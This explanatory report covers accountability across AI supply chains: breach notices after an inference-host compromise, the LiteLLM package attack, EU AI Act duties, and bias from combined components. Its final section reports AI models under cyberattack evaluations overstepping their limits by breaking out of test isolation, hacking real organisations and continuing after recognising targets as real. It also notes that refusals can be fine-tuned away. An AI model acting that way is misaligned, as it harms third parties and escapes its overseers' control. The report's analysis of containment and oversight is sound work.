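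Fireworks and Notion could both be right. Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, said the company's account-wide zero data retention (ZDR) setting does not erase batch files (large sets of requests uploaded for later processing) that a customer has already uploaded. The customer has to delete them, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026). The setting is also off by default. If Notion sent its chats for sorting in batches, Fireworks may have regarded them as the customer's stored files, while Notion thought the contract covered them. Notion's own customers had a similar gap in protection, because its ZDR promise to enterprises covered requests to model providers but not features such as Insights, for which Notion itself stores chats.

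### Cursor

Cursor gave the most detailed account of the three and accepted the most responsibility. Its *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key opened a storage area where Cursor shared records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Those sessions came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode.

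A small number of the records contained working passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into other services Cursor relied on, and copied archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of those credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

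Within weeks, a leaked key at an inference host led to malicious software on the computers of people who had never dealt with Fireworks. The incident also involved Anthropic's customers, although nobody had broken into Anthropic. A notice that described only the first loss, the session records, would have left out most of the danger.

Cursor says its own monitoring detected the intruder. It published a notice on 30 October, the day after the tampered extension appeared, and contacted affected users by email and inside the product. Where credentials had leaked, it sent administrators a list of the specific keys to replace and asked the companies that had issued them to cancel them. Such a list is more useful than the general advice to change passwords found in many breach notices.

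Cursor blames Fireworks for exposing the key, but it also describes the incident as involving "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". This is a fair division of blame, since Fireworks exposed the key but Cursor had left live passwords in files it gave to a supplier.

Cursor was allowed to train its own models on these records, so it was probably also their controller. If so, it would have to notify regulators and users itself, without waiting for any business customer to do so.

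### LiteLLM and Mercor

Fireworks had a contract with each customer, so customers knew whom to question. Attackers can also get in through free software, where no one has promised to report a breach.

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, much like an aggregator, but developers can run it on their own machines. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. They had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process and that attackers had compromised earlier that month. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the computers that installed them.

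Mercor, which pays specialists to write and grade training material for AI companies, announced at the end of the month that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack. A hacking group claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company.

Mercor had duties in both directions, to the specialists whose personal details it held and to the AI companies that were its customers. LiteLLM's authors owed Mercor very little. The library's open-source licence offers the software "as is", with no warranty, and has no clause on breaches. Article 33 doesn't apply either, because people who write a library never handle the data that passes through somebody else's copy of it, and so are not processors. For the same reason, a customer who studied Mercor's subprocessors would have had no reason to come across LiteLLM. (BerriAI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, also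 sells an enterprise version, and customers who pay for it can negotiate terms.)

The warning still spread quickly. A developer at another company, FutureSearch, noticed the malware when it crashed his computer and published his findings. PyPI blocked the package within hours. Everyone who was watching could read the same warning at the same time, whereas Fireworks' customers heard privately, on different days and in varying detail. But a public warning reaches only people who know they use the software. LiteLLM's maintainers had no list of everyone who had installed it, and many programs install it as a component, which is how the FutureSearch developer had received it.

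Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has partly closed this gap by requiring manufacturers of software products to warn the authorities of a severe security incident within 24 hours and to inform users. The rules target commercial products, so they leave out much of the free software that AI companies build on.

### What helped, and what the notices missed

Cutting off the supplier was the most reliable step. Uber did it on the day it heard from Fireworks, and Notion took one day. This prevents further loss through that connection but can't recover data already copied, and Cursor did it after the attacker had found other passwords and moved on. To cut off the supplier, Notion had to disable Insights, and Cursor moved all of its inference to other companies. A clinic whose notes tool depends on one host would need a replacement ready before it could do the same.

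Publicly naming Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, helped businesses that were not yet on anyone's list to notify, because any business could then check whether its own suppliers used Fireworks. This is a strong practical reason for the EDPB's demand that controllers know every subprocessor by name. A clinic that knew its host's name could read the host's bulletin on the day it appeared and call the developer that afternoon, instead of waiting up to eight days for notice under its contracts.

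The companies were much worse at working out what they had lost. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to datasets, then confirmed about a month later that datasets had been stolen. Notion's account of its loss grew from test data to real chats in less than a week, and by 17 November Notion had also reported exposed API keys for other companies' services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*). The GDPR allows notice in stages because early facts are often wrong, and Fireworks was right to tell Notion something on 2 November rather than wait for certainty. But a customer may read "no evidence of access" as "no access" and stop looking. A promise of zero retention makes this worse, because a customer who believes that a host stores nothing has little reason to keep track of what might be there, and so can't estimate the damage without the host's help.

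Monitoring also failed where it should have been strongest. Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage area from which the licences were stolen, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*. No alert went off, because the intruder logged in with valid credentials and the activity looked like Fireworks' normal work. A sudden download of nearly 150,000 people's records might have looked odd, but only if Uber knew how much data Fireworks normally read. Decoy files could also have exposed the theft, as planted credentials exposed the prompt thefts.

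David recommends that each key work only from the supplier's own network and give access to as little data as possible. Cursor has since tightened network restrictions across its suppliers where it could. A thief could not use a network-restricted key from a rented server. But the key would still work from inside the supplier's network, and on 24 October the attackers were running their own program on Fireworks' machines.

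## How do safety duties travel between model providers and application developers?

Information about how the model behaves has to pass up the chain to the clinic, as breach notices do. For example, the model behind the notes tool might tend to make up a dose when the recording is unclear. The company that trained it may have seen this in its own testing or in testing it commissioned, but the doctor correcting the note needs to watch for it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 covers some of the steps between the company and the doctor, and contracts have to cover the rest.

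Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses a system in its work. In the clinic's chain, the notes developer is the provider of an AI system and the clinic is its deployer. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and fit into many products.

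The inference host's role is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules, a company that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. Merely hosting another company's model therefore probably doesn't make the host responsible for it.

### What model providers must disclose

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and to keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 53*). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must offer this documentation without being asked.

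The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its licence and acceptable use policies, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the tools a developer needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer can use this to work out whether a long consultation will fit into one request, but not how often the model invents a dose, because the list leaves out test results. The provider records those in separate documentation under Article 53(1)(a), which it shows to the authorities on request.

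A developer could still argue that it is entitled to more than the minimum list, because Article 53(1)(b) also requires the documentation to give developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The provider may reply that the same article protects its trade secrets. I think the developer has the better argument when the information concerns a known weakness, since a company can usually describe what its model gets wrong without revealing how it built the model.

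The model provider has to give its documentation only to the developer. A clinic that uses the developer's application doesn't build systems, so it has no right to that documentation and depends on what the developer passes on.

Even the developer may get less documentation when the model is open-weight. Article 53(2) exempts providers from both kinds of documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The published information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, which helps developers. The Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption never applies to models with "systemic risk", a class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs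 to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A developer can also be responsible for a model it had no part in training. Some model makers outside the EU exclude European use in their terms. If such a maker has clearly ruled out the EU market and a developer still builds the model into a product for European clinics, the Commission would treat the developer as the model's provider. The developer would then have to provide documentation on the model's training.

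### How a customer becomes the provider

Most of the Act's safety duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment or sorting emergency patients, and AI in regulated products that need outside approval, such as some medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy, make human oversight possible and assess whether it complies with the Act before selling it. A tool that only drafts notes for a doctor to correct probably isn't high-risk. If the developer adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, the tool could become a medical device that needs outside approval, and the high-risk duties would apply.

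Under Article 25(1), set out on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company can take over the provider's role in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

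The last of these could apply to the clinic. If it started using the notes tool to rank emergency patients by urgency, perhaps by changing a few lines of instructions, it would change the tool's purpose to a listed one. The clinic would then be the provider and have a manufacturer's duties without a manufacturer's knowledge of the tool.

It isn't always clear whether somebody has changed a system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to identify. For example, a chatbot that its maker advertises for "any task" may not have a purpose specific enough to change.

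### The 2026 amendments

When the role passes to the clinic under Article 25, the developer stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. The original Act already required it to cooperate, to supply the necessary information and to give reasonable technical access. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, makes this more specific. According to the Official Journal text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first provider must now, where relevant:

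- supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance;
- tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes";
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This is the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to report that a system invents doses. But the first provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful first provider has good reason to add that sentence to its terms, since doing so is easy. A clinic that ignored the restriction would become the provider and have no claim to help from the first provider, which understood the tool.

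These duties fall on whoever first marketed the *system*, which in the clinic's case is the notes developer. To get cooperation from the company that made the *model*, the developer has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies something for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. While the amendments were still under negotiation, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and to make breaches punishable. The final text adds AI models to the list of things a third party may supply. The opt-out for first providers doesn't apply to these agreements.

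In its briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper expects such contracts to settle who handles testing, logging, model updates, failure modes and audit rights. Its example is an insurance claims tool that an integrator customises on top of a third party's model. The insurer has to know who can explain the model, who controls its updates and who will help with the conformity assessment.

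Unlike Article 28 of the GDPR, Article 25(4) of the AI Act does not require suppliers to pass their duties on to their own suppliers. On a narrow reading, it covers only the aggregator, because the developer buys from it. A broader reading would also cover the inference host, whose service the system uses, but the developer would then need a written agreement with a company that the aggregator may replace between requests.

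Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who offer tools and components to the public under a free and open-source licence from its requirement for a written agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A developer who builds a high-risk system on downloaded open weights therefore needs a written agreement with the model's maker, which may not know the developer exists. A maker with a million downloads won't negotiate with each downloader. It might publish standard terms alongside the weights, but it is uncertain whether terms that promise no technical access or assistance would satisfy the article. The maker may also be exempt from writing documentation under Article 53, in which case the law would require it to agree on what help it will give developers but not to write the document they would most want.

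The amendments also let authorities fine providers and other "operators" who breach these parts of Article 25. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and some medium-sized companies). The Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers and similar roles, which may not include an inference host or cloud host that only supplies a service. If it doesn't, the host would still have to sign an agreement, but no authority could fine it under this provision for refusing.

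### Dates and regulators

Article 25 is among the rules that the amendments postponed, so developers can't rely on any of it yet.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including documentation for developers | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties and Article 25, for listed purposes such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
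| High-risk duties and Article 25, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, warns companies not to use the extra time to delay, because risk management and documentation take a long time to build. For developers, this matters most in contracts. A developer that signs a three-year agreement with a model supplier today will still be bound by it when Article 25 applies, so it would do well to ask for the agreed help now.

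The rules for medical devices may also become weaker before they apply. Where existing product law gives equal or better protection, the amendments allow the Commission to limit several of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25. It has until August 2027 to decide which duties to limit.

A chain of separate companies also answers to separate regulators. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, supervises all general-purpose models. According to Recital 31 of the amendments, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office also has sole charge of a system built on such a model if the same company or corporate group made both. There are exceptions, notably where a sector has its own supervisor. When a small developer builds on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the system.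 The national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model. A fault that appears only when the model and system are combined could easily take longer to investigate than one inside a single company.

### Does fine-tuning make a developer a model provider?

Many developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The notes developer might use several thousand well-written clinical notes. The result is in some sense a new model, so the Commission had to decide when the developer takes on a model provider's duties.

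Its answer depends on the amount of computation. A developer normally becomes a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Often the developer can't know that figure. Annex XII doesn't require providers to disclose it to developers, although it is part of the documentation for the authorities. If the developer can't estimate it either, a fallback applies:

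| Original model | Threshold for the fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Training computation known or estimated | One third of it |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Unknown, any other general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the main rule sets the threshold at 10^24, thirty times the fallback. A developer who doesn't know the training figure could therefore acquire duties that a competitor who knows it would not.

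The notes developer is far below both thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, that the model reads. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 50,000 consultations of 2,000 tokens each would therefore take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is roughly one 800th of the lower threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test and calls the test forward-looking. If a developer fine-tunes a closed model through its maker's interface, the Commission thinks that control over the weights may decide whether the developer or the maker made the modification.

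The few developers who cross the threshold have duties only for what they changed. They must document the modification and the new training data, and adopt a copyright policy for those data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the developer must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks itself. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification.

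That reasoning seems sound for large modifications, but it is a weak guide to small ones. Computation measures how much further training a developer has done, and very little training can undo a safety measure. Researchers have removed most of a model's learned refusals with a few hundred examples, using far less computation than any of these thresholds. The original provider can't foresee that either. The guidelines leave some room to deal with it, because their test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But the Commission's FAQ presents the figure as the rule, and developers will probably read it that way, although neither document binds the courts.

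If the fine-tuning falls below the threshold, the fine-tuned model has no provider of its own. The original maker has documented the original model, and the developer is responsible for its product as a system, under the high-risk rules if the product is high-risk. In the clinic's case, possibly no one has to document how the fine-tuning changed the model.

### Usage policies

Model providers also control how people use their models, mostly through usage policies like Anthropic's, which developers have to pass on to their own customers. The AI Act makes acceptable use policies part of the documentation that developers receive, but it doesn't oblige anyone to enforce them.

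A provider that runs its own model can enforce its policy by filtering out requests or suspending the account that sent them. But the account belongs to the developer, or to an aggregator that serves thousands of developers. If one doctor using the developer's tool breaks the policy, the provider may not be able to identify that doctor's requests unless the developer attaches an identifier to each user. Suspending the account would cut off every clinic that uses the tool. Under zero data retention, the provider also has little evidence to show a developer who disputes an accusation.

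Providers also build their rules into the model. OpenAI's published specification ranks its own instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. *Position is Power* cites research in which models often failed to follow complex constraints of this kind, particularly in long conversations. So the ranking helps, but developers can't assume the model will always follow it.

None of this works once a developer has downloaded the weights. The maker has no account to suspend, the inference host decides which filters to run, and the developer can fine-tune away refusals it doesn't want. The maker could still sue somebody who broke the licence, but only if it found out, and in a long chain the evidence would be in text it never receives.

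European law also limits the terms of such a licence if the maker wants the open-source exemption. The Commission requires the licence to generally permit use for any purpose, though it accepts specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on building weapons would probably qualify, but a long usage policy copied from a commercial service, with rules on marketing and reselling, probably wouldn't.

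Safety terms can also disappear when people pass the model on. The Commission expects an open licence to let people modify a model and redistribute the result under different terms, unless the original licence requires the same or comparable ones. A developer might therefore get a modified copy from a third company under a licence with no safety terms, and use it in a way the original provider had prohibited without breaching any of its own agreements.

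### Safety knowledge that no single company has

Documentation and usage policies can pass on only what someone already knows. Some faults arise from how a system's parts fit together, and two studies help explain why a chain of companies may miss them.

Such faults can arise when companies in a chain add system prompts without seeing each other's. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested wording for developers that told the model to refuse to reveal its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". *Position is Power* tested whether the layer that contains a piece of information affects a model's output. The researchers took 50 descriptions of people, mostly from categories that the GDPR protects, such as religion, political opinion and health. They gave each description to six commercial models, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and compared the results with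 those from prompts without the description.

In one experiment, the models wrote descriptions of different groups, and the researchers measured how positive or negative the wording was. In another, the models ranked groups for a share of a resource across 40 scenarios. All six models' descriptions were more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference grew with model size. System prompts could also move the rankings further from the baseline than user messages did.

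The notes developer could run into this without doing anything unusual. To make the notes more relevant, it might move "the patient has a history of depression" from the transcript to the system prompt. The doctor would see the same fact in the record either way and couldn't tell that where the developer had put it had affected the wording.

The experiment shows that a choice made in one layer affects the output, and that users can't see the choice. It didn't stack prompts from several companies, so it doesn't measure how much harm that practice does. The researchers could write the developer's prompt but couldn't see the model makers' prompts either, so they couldn't tell how much of the effect came from each layer. All six models were on sale by early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

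Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, examined hiring software, where one company's program often reads the CVs, another's ranks the applicants and the employer sets the cut-off. They reviewed research from three academic databases and analysed the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They concluded, without running an experiment, that a component can be unbiased when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once connected to others.

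Two hiring programs can each pass a discrimination test but fail it when used together. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Suppose the CV reader passes on applicants from one group at 85% of the rate for another, and the ranking program then does the same with those who are left. Each vendor could truthfully tell the employer that its product satisfies the rule, but together the programs select the first group at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the other's rate, which is below the threshold.

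Some harms from combining products wouldn't show up in figures for each product alone. For example, a CV-reading program might drop every applicant's explanation of career gaps, which is harmless until a ranking program marks down unexplained gaps. Most of the applicants who lose out may then be mothers. Neither product is biased on its own, and each vendor could reasonably say that the other should change.

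Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if every company cooperated fully. That seems too strong, because an employer with its applicants' demographic data could compare who applied with who got through without understanding any of the software. With the vendors' help, it could also swap one component at a time to find the cause. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the companies don't cooperate and often have no duty to. Under the New York law, all the duties fall on employers, vendors may refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, and job platforms needn't share the applicant data an audit requires.

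The results in New York have been poor. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports, and a review of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and unclear methods. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, since an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool posts nothing. But outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that broke the law, which is also a weakness.

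### Who should answer for the whole system?

New York's law reflects the view that the organisation using an AI tool should answer for what the tool does. NHS England's guidance on notes tools takes a similar approach. There is a good case for this, because the organisation chose the tool, knows what it is for and can stop using it. The people affected know who the organisation is, whereas a patient could hardly be expected to find the inference host. An organisation that can't pass on the blame also has a strong reason to question its suppliers.

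The objection is that users are then accountable for things they can neither see nor change. Sharma and Molamohammadi think such laws help create the accountability gap because they assume the employer controls the whole hiring process, as it did when people read the CVs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument that a person can fairly be held accountable only if they have both knowledge and control at the same time, a condition that few companies in an AI supply chain meet.

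*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a middle position in which the regulated user remains primarily responsible, but companies further up the supply chain share the duty according to what each contributed to the risk, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI models and cloud services, funded the project. Keeping users primarily responsible would suit such a supplier, though sharing the duty would not.

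If a model provider knows about a weakness and doesn't tell the user, the obvious remedy is a duty to disclose it. The Article 25 amendments require something close to that from the first provider of a system. If a risk arises only when the parts are combined, upstream providers have nothing to disclose, and somebody has to test the finished product. The notes developer is best placed to do this because it chooses the components and can test again whenever it changes the model or the host. The clinic can check how often the notes are wrong, and the model provider can report what its own tests found.

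The AI Act divides the work roughly this way, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027, and the notes tool is probably not high-risk. The model provider would still owe the developer documentation, but the clinic would have to write the rest of this division into its own contract. The developer would also have to get matching terms from an aggregator that may never have asked its hosts for any.

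## Who answers when safety testing is subcontracted?

Model providers also have suppliers, some of which test new models for dangerous abilities. Providers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. All three named the same outside tester, Irregular.

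Irregular is a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it typically tells a model that it is in a safe environment, instructs it to carry out a cyberattack and scores the attempt. It then recommends safeguards. A tester that handles no customer data isn't a subprocessor, so Article 28 of the GDPR doesn't cover it and no subprocessor list has to include it. The clinic may therefore depend on Irregular's work without knowing that the company exists.

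### Models that left their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal evaluation in which the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. Irregular had no part in that evaluation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models had broken out again until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

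The news prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model reached the internet while working in or with Irregular's environment and got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so at first they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

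Similar cases followed at OpenAI, Meta and Google, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests companies' models itself.

| Models and what they reached | Who ran the test environment | Why the internet was within reach | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI | The models got around the isolation | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review |
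| OpenAI: a real website | Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Irregular |
| Meta: one organisation | Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Unclear |
| Google: three companies | Irregular, according to The Wall Street Journal | Connection open by mistake | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: outside accounts and services | UK AISI | UK AISI allowed it | UK AISI |

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that every incident disclosed by then had involved Irregular's test environment. That is wrong about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI (2026) described as separate in its 4 August statement about outside testers.

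### Who set up the tests and who watched them

In Anthropic's case, Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional target, while Anthropic wrote the instructions. These ruled out internet access, but the network allowed it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had checked the instructions against the network. Nobody was watching closely enough to catch the mistake, and Anthropic did not find the earliest incidents, which dated from April, until late July.

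Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, for which Irregular had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain. Several customers' models then targeted the real company. Irregular traces the publicly disclosed cases to this scenario and doesn't consider them materially separate incidents.

Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with that, because each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. In one, a model published harmful software on a public index, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not targeted. An open connection, rather than a badly chosen name, explains that incident.

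The companies also differ in how much fault they accept:

- Anthropic listed checks that both it and Irregular could have made, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise about repairs and stops short of admitting legal liability.
- OpenAI attributed its case to Irregular's configuration. It promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and incident reporting with outside testers.
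- Meta put the cause on a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, as Shepparton News reported.
- Google said it had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures. It reported no damage and did not consider the behaviour a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).
- Irregular accepted that it had missed the matching name and had made internet access available unintentionally.
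- UK AISI had switched internet access on so that the models could download tools. It told them which networks to attack but not how they could use the internet, and it identifies this as a possible cause.

The open connection was mainly Irregular's failure. But a provider that turns off a model's usual safeguards and hands it over for hacking tests has good reason to check for itself that the test environment is isolated. The provider is also responsible for what the model does after identifying a target as real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did so in all four runs and carried on, whereas a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

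Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of apparent attacks. Anthropic's figures work out at about one run in 23,500. These points explain why it is difficult to find bad behaviour by reading logs, but a test that should have no internet access can be monitored more simply, because any outside connection is a fault, whatever the model is doing with it.

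### One tester for several providers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google compete with one another and arranged their testing separately. But Irregular ran the same scenario on several customers' models, so one unlucky name in it sent models from different companies to the same stranger's website. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this a single point of failure. Two suppliers have the same weakness when they unknowingly share a cloud host.

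A shared tester also weakens the evidence in providers' safety reports. A provider may publish a score from an environment that another company built, and the score can be wrong in ways the provider can't see. For example, if a model spends its run attacking a real website, its score doesn't measure what the test was designed to measure. If several providers use the same flawed scenario, their reports can agree and all be wrong. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check the set-up.

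Moving all tests in-house wouldn't solve the problem, since OpenAI's models broke out of OpenAI's own environment. Outside testers also offer some independence and scenarios that a provider might not think of. A tester that works for several providers can spread a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later.

The public had to wait longer. Irregular delayed its own report until its customers had commented, and Google did not confirm its case until 18 September. A tester that depends on its customers for work and lets them comment before it publishes is a poor source of early warnings for anyone else.

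Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This is a form of flow-down based on Anthropic's own policy. The AI Act's rules on supplier agreements probably wouldn't require it, because they cover what goes into a high-risk system and Irregular supplies only a test.

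### The Commission's questions

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's first requests to leading providers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

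Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

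The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to their providers, so the Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic under them but not Irregular. American officials have also directed their questions at the providers. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment, monitoring and process for authorising weaker safeguards during tests, although Meta had blamed its tester. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

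Providers don't always have to report breaches. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

### Does the AI Act cover tests?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, and nobody planned to test these models on a third party's network.

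Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, centred on placing a product on the market and putting it into service. It fits poorly with a model that has never been on sale but has interacted with real systems.

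The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, and the Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources described another way the Act could apply, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

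The Commission's case should be strongest for models that were already on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before release. Irregular says its customers usually submit the model they plan to release and a baseline model for comparison, which may well be on sale already. The case is weaker for unreleased models, such as the internal-only OpenAI model behind much of the activity in the Hugging Face breach.

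If a failed safety test can lead to a fine, providers may run fewer realistic tests or disclose less about them. But testers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, so exempting tests would exclude a period when the model is unusually dangerous. A duty to contain and monitor tests would address both concerns better than a ban on risky tests.

The Commission's powers would be awkward to use even if the Act applied. It can restrict or recall a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out in Soares's article that a provider can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests requiring specific measures, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. Meta has not, according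 to Euronews (2026).

### What the outsider can claim by contract

The organisations that the models broke into were outside the testing chain. Irregular's contracts with its customers can decide which party bears a loss, but outsiders normally can't enforce those contracts. A testing contract could include a clause that outsiders can enforce, like the one that lets a controller instruct a subprocessor after the processor goes bankrupt. The parties would have little reason to add such a clause unless they were required to.

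A narrow exception may apply where a model signed up for a service. In the UK AISI test, an OpenAI model registered accounts with outside internet companies. Those companies could argue that whoever ran the model accepted their terms of use and then broke them, though a court would first have to decide whether an AI agent can accept terms for its operator. Hugging Face or another victim might also be a provider's customer or supplier, but a contract about something else may not cover a break-in. An outsider's better claims therefore probably lie outside contract law.

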